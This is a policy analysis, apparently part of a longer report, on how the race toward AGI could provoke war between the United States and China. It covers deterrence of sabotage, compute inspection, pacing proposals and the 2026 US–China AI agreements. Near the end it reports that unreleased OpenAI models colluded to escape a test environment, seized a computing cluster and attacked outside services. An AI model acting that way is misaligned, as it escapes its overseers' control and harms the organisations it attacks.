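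Concentrating computing in a few sites makes an attack more worthwhile. Suppose a rival could destroy eight data centers before the defender stopped it. A country that keeps its computing in ten large sites would lose 80 percent of it, and a country with forty smaller sites would lose 20 percent. But placing chips far apart slows a training run, because they must constantly exchange data.

A country can use AI in its nuclear warning and command systems, or to hunt for its rival's nuclear-armed missiles and submarines. Either use could make a government doubt that it would have the time or the weapons to retaliate, and so give it a reason to fire early.

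If a country can halt a deployment, its rival can demand a halt instead of attacking. But a halt reassures the rival less if it can be quickly reversed. A laboratory that stops a training run can resume it the next day from a saved copy. An army that sent its reservists home in 1914 would have needed days to call them back, so its neighbors could have relaxed for at least that long.

| Feature | Raises the risk of war | Lowers the risk of war | How it works |
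|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of progress | Rivals have to guess, or can see a leader pulling away | Rivals can see that nobody is near a decisive lead | Governments act on what they think the other side has |
| Length of a lead | Long and likely to last | Short or doubtful | The follower asks whether it can catch up without force |
| Location of computing | A few exposed sites | Many protected sites | An attack tempts a rival more if it would achieve more |
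| Links to nuclear forces | AI influences launch decisions or tracks a rival's weapons | People decide, and both sides trust their second strike | Fear of losing the ability to retaliate favors firing early |
| Ability to stop | Nobody can undo the deployment | The owner can stop it, and the rival can check that it stays stopped | A rival must act before an irreversible step, but can wait before a reversible one |

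The links between AI and nuclear weapons matter most, because a mistake there could kill millions of people within an hour. The other features mainly affect decisions that governments make over weeks or months. The nuclear links are also the easiest to limit, because a country gains little from letting software help decide on a launch.

### Whether a slow or a fast approach to AGI is more dangerous

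The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the worst danger is a long period in which everyone expects AGI and nobody knows who is close to it. She starts from Jervis's security dilemma. Outsiders can count missiles, but progress in AI lies in code, data and private computing clusters. States that cannot measure a rival's progress assume the worst, and may want to strike before the rival gets stronger. Her example is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

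Kreps therefore wants countries to move quickly while letting rivals see their test results and roughly how much computing power they use. Countries would not need to publish their models. She also hopes AGI will make crises safer once it arrives. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions. If several governments' simulations gave similar results, those governments would misjudge one another less.

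Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks the speed of the race is the danger. He points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do. Companies used to hold some finished models back for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. Governments would face similar pressure. The nuclear powers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and establish contact between their armed forces. With AI, Brundage writes, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months.

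Kreps and Brundage in effect make opposite guesses about how much a faster approach to AGI would raise the monthly risk of war, which nobody has measured. Suppose a slow approach takes ten years and carries a 0.1 percent chance of war each month, or about 11 percent in total. A fast approach that takes two years carries the same total risk if the monthly chance is 0.5 percent. Going five times as fast is therefore safer only if it makes each month less than five times as dangerous.

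Kreps's proposal depends more on openness than on speed, and a race tends to reduce openness. She acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it discloses its progress while its rival hides its own. Her Cold War example is also ambiguous. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons. Some historians think this exposure of Soviet weakness helped persuade Nikita Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year. If they are right, better information about who was ahead made the next crisis more likely.

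The AI Futures Project's latest forecast is also much closer to Brundage's timetable than to Kreps's. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If the forecast is right, the long, unclear approach to AGI that Kreps feared will not happen, and going faster would shorten the wait only slightly. Her concern about guesswork still applies, because a government could misjudge its rival during a few months of confusion.

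### Mueller's three ways to discourage an attack

Karl Mueller observes that fear alone does not start a war. A government must also decide that attacking is a good idea, and most frightened governments have decided it was not. He sorts the ways to influence that decision into three strategies.

A country can limit what an attack on its AI would achieve by hiding or hardening its sites, defending them actively, and keeping spare capacity. The country pays for most of this in advance, whether or not anyone attacks, and the attacker can pick whatever weak point remains. Protection also discourages an attacker less when attacking costs almost nothing, since a hacker who fails can try again the next day without the expense of another missile strike. Mueller allows that a country might also protect itself by striking its rival's weapons first, though he warns that this could start a major war.

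A country can instead threaten to retaliate. This should work well against a large missile attack, because everyone would know who launched it and both sides have nuclear weapons. It works less well against an attack that corrupts a training run, because the victim may not know who was responsible, and damaging the attacker's AI in return may not be enough punishment. A country that is losing the race might accept the loss of its weaker program to cripple the stronger one.

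The remaining strategy is to make peace more attractive by reassuring the rival or rewarding it. Mueller cites the warning example of Japan, which attacked a stronger country in 1941 because its leaders found the alternative unbearable. Chinese leaders who expected to lose the race decisively might feel the same way. Reassurance could include joint projects between companies, or openness about what the United States plans to do with its lead. But promises can be broken, so Mueller prefers benefits that continue only as long as both sides behave well.

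The strategies can support each other. Suppose an attacker would gain 20 from sabotage and lose 50 from retaliation, but the victim has only a 30 percent chance of identifying it. The attacker's expected loss is 15, so sabotage is worthwhile. If spare data centers and backup copies reduce the gain to 10, it no longer is. Better detective work that raised the chance of identification to 50 percent would have the same effect, because the expected loss would rise to 25.

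Measures that lower the risk of war can also conflict with each other. A country cannot both protect its data centers from attack and leave them exposed as a sign of good faith. It could also use the missiles it keeps for retaliation to attack first. Mueller therefore favors steps that threaten nobody, such as spare capacity and better ways to trace a cyberattack. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, but admits that governments have little control over this because AI companies attract investors by promising enormous power.

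### Resilience without threats of sabotage

Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a fuller policy based on resilience, called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would disperse and protect its AI infrastructure and prepare its hospitals, power companies and other services to keep working through an attack.

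Mazarr thinks MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, but MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first. He also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. New drugs would still need trials and new weapons would still need factories, so no country would gain control over the rest in a single day.

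This is a good reason to expect less panic, but parts of the plan are weak. A promise not to attack is easy to make. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first, and Western governments put little trust in it. Mazarr says pledges would only be a start. Better intelligence could also cause alarm, because a hacker who has broken into a laboratory to measure its progress could corrupt its next model. The plan also depends on progress being gradual enough to calm leaders on all sides. Mazarr expects it to be, but that is harder to assume if AI has already doubled the pace of research at one company.

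The "AGI Rideout" strategy that Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026 relies less on a gradual transition. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and to develop defenses against AI-enabled forces that rivals may field. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes and to leave American leaders with more choices afterward, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

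An advantage of Rideout is that Washington could begin it without Beijing's agreement. But some defenses against AI-enabled forces would look threatening to the other side. A system that tracks hostile drones back to their launchers, for instance, can also find the launchers before any drone takes off. Resilience against attack would also do little to stop a company from losing control of its own AI.

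### When protection looks like a breakout

Both resilience plans would protect data centers, which worries supporters of MAIM. If a country began burying its largest data centers, a rival might conclude that it was preparing to build superintelligence where nobody could stop it. The rival would then have a reason to attack before the work was finished.

Liège shows that the timing of defensive work matters. Moltke's plan depended on gaps between the forts that Belgium would close only when it mobilized. If Belgium had closed them years earlier, he would have had no reason to rush. But if it had announced in 1913 that it would close them within two years, the German army would have had a deadline for attacking.

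A country that wants to protect its data centers without causing alarm should therefore do it early, before other countries fear its models, and spread the work over many sites instead of sheltering one secret project. It could also leave some evidence visible, such as how much electricity each site uses. This would have been easier a few years ago, because as of late 2026 the largest data centers already exist and companies are building more as quickly as they can.

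Protection against theft raises a similar problem, because a rival that cannot steal a model will stay behind for longer. Brundage nevertheless thinks the United States and China might each want the other's laboratories to be secure, because neither wants a terrorist group to steal a model that could help make a biological weapon. He compares this to nuclear command systems, which each country would generally prefer the other to guard well.

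### Telling military AI from civilian AI

A government could worry less about a rival's data centers if it could tell which ones served the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe think this is now nearly impossible, and that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. The same model can plan deliveries or coordinate drones. To tell which, inspectors would need access to code and data that could expose business secrets and military weaknesses. Nuclear inspections are easier because a foreign government learns little about the host's tanks and aircraft by visiting a power reactor.

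One proposed solution is to deliberately make military AI look different from civilian AI, using rockets as a precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, the missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads and used liquid fuel. The change was meant to help the missiles survive an attack, but it also made them easy to distinguish from space rockets.

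A small group of leading states and companies, which Vaynman and Volpe call a cartel, would set rules with a similar effect for AI. Military systems might have to carry a hidden digital mark, run on special chips, work on separate networks, or record their reasoning in a form that people can check. Members would sell advanced military AI only to countries that followed the rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group works in a comparable way, and it kept India out of much nuclear trade until granting it a disputed exemption in 2008. Companies might join because membership would open government markets and bring state help with the costs.

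Marks on military systems would show a rival only the systems that their owner chose to declare. A country could cheat by leaving the mark off and calling the system civilian. The rules would be more useful if inspectors could confirm that a large civilian data center was not running military software. Marks would also help an enemy choose its targets, which gives armed forces a reason to resist them. Commercial models are already used for military work, as Claude was with the Maven targeting system during the war with Iran.

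Vaynman and Volpe say their proposed cartel would work only if cheating brings a limited advantage, any secret lead is short, and the first country to reach AGI cannot eliminate its rivals. If these conditions hold, the risk of a preventive war is already fairly low, so the cartel would mainly help prevent smaller misunderstandings, such as mistaking a fleet of delivery drones for a military one.

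### Checking limits on computing power

Brundage is more hopeful about inspection because he would begin with the chips instead of the models. A few companies make nearly all the most advanced chips, and each chip can do only a limited number of calculations per second. If a country can show how it used most of its computing power, only the remainder, which Brundage calls "dark compute", could be used for a secret project.

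Suppose a country has a million advanced chips, and inspectors can account for 97 percent of their work, leaving the equivalent of 30,000 chips unaccounted for. If a leading model takes 100,000 chips three months to train, the hidden chips would need ten months. Inspectors can miss some chips as long as a secret project would be too slow to overtake the open ones. However, if better methods halved the work, the secret project would need only five months. Inspection is also harder because China is learning to make more of its own chips and a country can rent computing power in somebody else's data centers.

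Special hardware might confirm that a data center is keeping to a limit without revealing the model, which would answer part of Vaynman and Volpe's objection about secrets. Engineers have yet to show that this works well enough for two rivals to rely on it. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that a consortium of government and industry coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. It also proposed that philanthropists fund prizes for inspection technology. Past arms agreements needed years of such preparation.

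Openness can also show a rival where to strike. This matters less for the buildings, because the biggest data centers are visible from space and use enough electricity to be hard to hide. The more sensitive information is about cooling, spare parts, backup copies and the people who could restart the work. An agreement could let inspectors measure computing without showing them these details.

Brundage would give access to chips to countries that accept inspection and punish the others with tariffs or embargoes. In extreme cases, he would allow a group of countries to threaten force. He distinguishes this from an ordinary preventive attack because everyone would know the rule in advance. Clear rules would make such an attack more predictable, but attacking a nuclear power would still be almost as dangerous.

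### Sharing the benefits

Countries would have less reason to race if the loser could expect to do well. In the earlier example from Tan's model, the incentive to go first disappears once the follower receives a little over a third of AGI's value. A leading country could share medical discoveries, sell access to its models or help poorer countries build power plants and data centers.

A promise to share after winning is hard to believe, for the same reason that Germany could not rely on Russia to be generous in 1917. Benefits that begin now and continue year by year are more convincing, because the other side can check that they are still arriving. However, the other side may put what it receives to military use. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. A general AI model would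 be even easier to adapt for military use.

American policy in late 2026 points away from sharing. Shortly before Trump met Xi in November, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new limits as a test of the two countries' improved relations. Export limits may prolong the American lead, but they also give Beijing evidence that Washington means to hold China back.

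### Proposals to slow the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI research. IFP reports that several industry leaders have also suggested they would support managing the speed of AI development. They include Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis.

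The letter did not define pacing, so IFP defines it as a measure that would take effect only if AI research became dangerous. Experts would first decide which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety work or to new uses of existing models. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP is considering a future in which, without pacing, leaps as large as Anthropic's Mythos could come every week or even every day.

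Slowing AI deployment by even a year could reduce the risk of war. In Powell's example, the declining state attacks if its rival gains strength in one year, but not if the same gain takes two. A slower shift in power gives the leader time to offer concessions and the follower time to respond without force.

Two details of IFP's plan could weaken this effect. First, the plan would pair pacing with tighter chip controls to extend the American lead. This would give the United States more time to be careful, but China might see an offer to slow down as an attempt to make China's disadvantage permanent. Second, the plan would move computing power from research to deployment, including military deployment. A rival may fear a thousand new AI-guided missiles more than a better model in a laboratory. To reassure other countries, pacing also needs a limit on military uses.

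A company or country that slows down alone also risks being overtaken. IFP therefore recommends that the United States use its new dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for periods of rapid progress and prepare ways to check compliance. This work would be difficult to finish in time if AI research is fully automated by 2028, as leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

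China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterward both governments published statements, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The statements match on the main points, which are that the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents.

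The American text uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" to mean AI in general, because Trump dislikes the term AI. The White House said the next round of the dialogue would be held "by November", and Beijing said "in November". Neither government's sentence about the channel defines an incident, names the office that would answer, or sets a time limit for a reply.

China's foreign ministry also said that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could matter more than the AI channel in a military clash, but as of September the two sides had only agreed to sign it.

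The November meeting in Shenzhen produced less in writing. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in public, Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety and said that people should stay in control of the technology. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

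| What | When | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | September | Written statements by both governments |
| Channel for AI incidents | September | Written statements by both governments |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications | September | Written Chinese statement that the two sides would sign one |
| "Guardrails" for AI | November | Press reports and remarks by Trump, without details |
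| People involved in all military decisions that use AI | November | Bessent's description on television |

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work. The agreement's wording, like the phrase "human in the loop", would cover an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi reached a narrower but firmer agreement that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

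### The incident channel and the telegrams of July 1914

Europe's governments had plenty of ways to communicate in July 1914. They had the telegraph and ambassadors in every capital, and Kaiser Wilhelm and Tsar Nicholas wrote to each other directly. One message from Wilhelm led Nicholas to cancel Russia's first order for general mobilization. A direct line can therefore delay a dangerous step, at least when the recipient still has the power to stop it.

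But more contact also gave the leaders more chances to make mistakes. Nicholas's telegram about Russia's early preparations infuriated Wilhelm, and the German ambassador misread Grey on 1 August. The leaders also could not share facts that their own officers had kept from them. Bethmann Hollweg could not have warned the Russians about the planned attack on Liège, because he did not know about it.

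An AI channel could fail for the same reason. In July 2026, according to IFP, several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to escape from a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. If they had attacked a Chinese ministry, the American government could have used the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack, but only after the company had noticed and reported it. Chinese officials would still have had to decide whether to believe the explanation. Prompt reporting by companies, and a practice of sharing technical evidence in smaller cases, would make the channel more useful.

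The channel suits problems that develop over hours or days, such as a suspicious intrusion or a failed training run that looks like sabotage. It would probably be too slow for a fifteen-minute drone battle. For such a battle, the two armed forces would need to agree beforehand on rules, such as how far apart their machines must stay and what each side will do if they collide.

A crisis hotline helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon then asked for a call between the two countries' defense ministers, and China declined.
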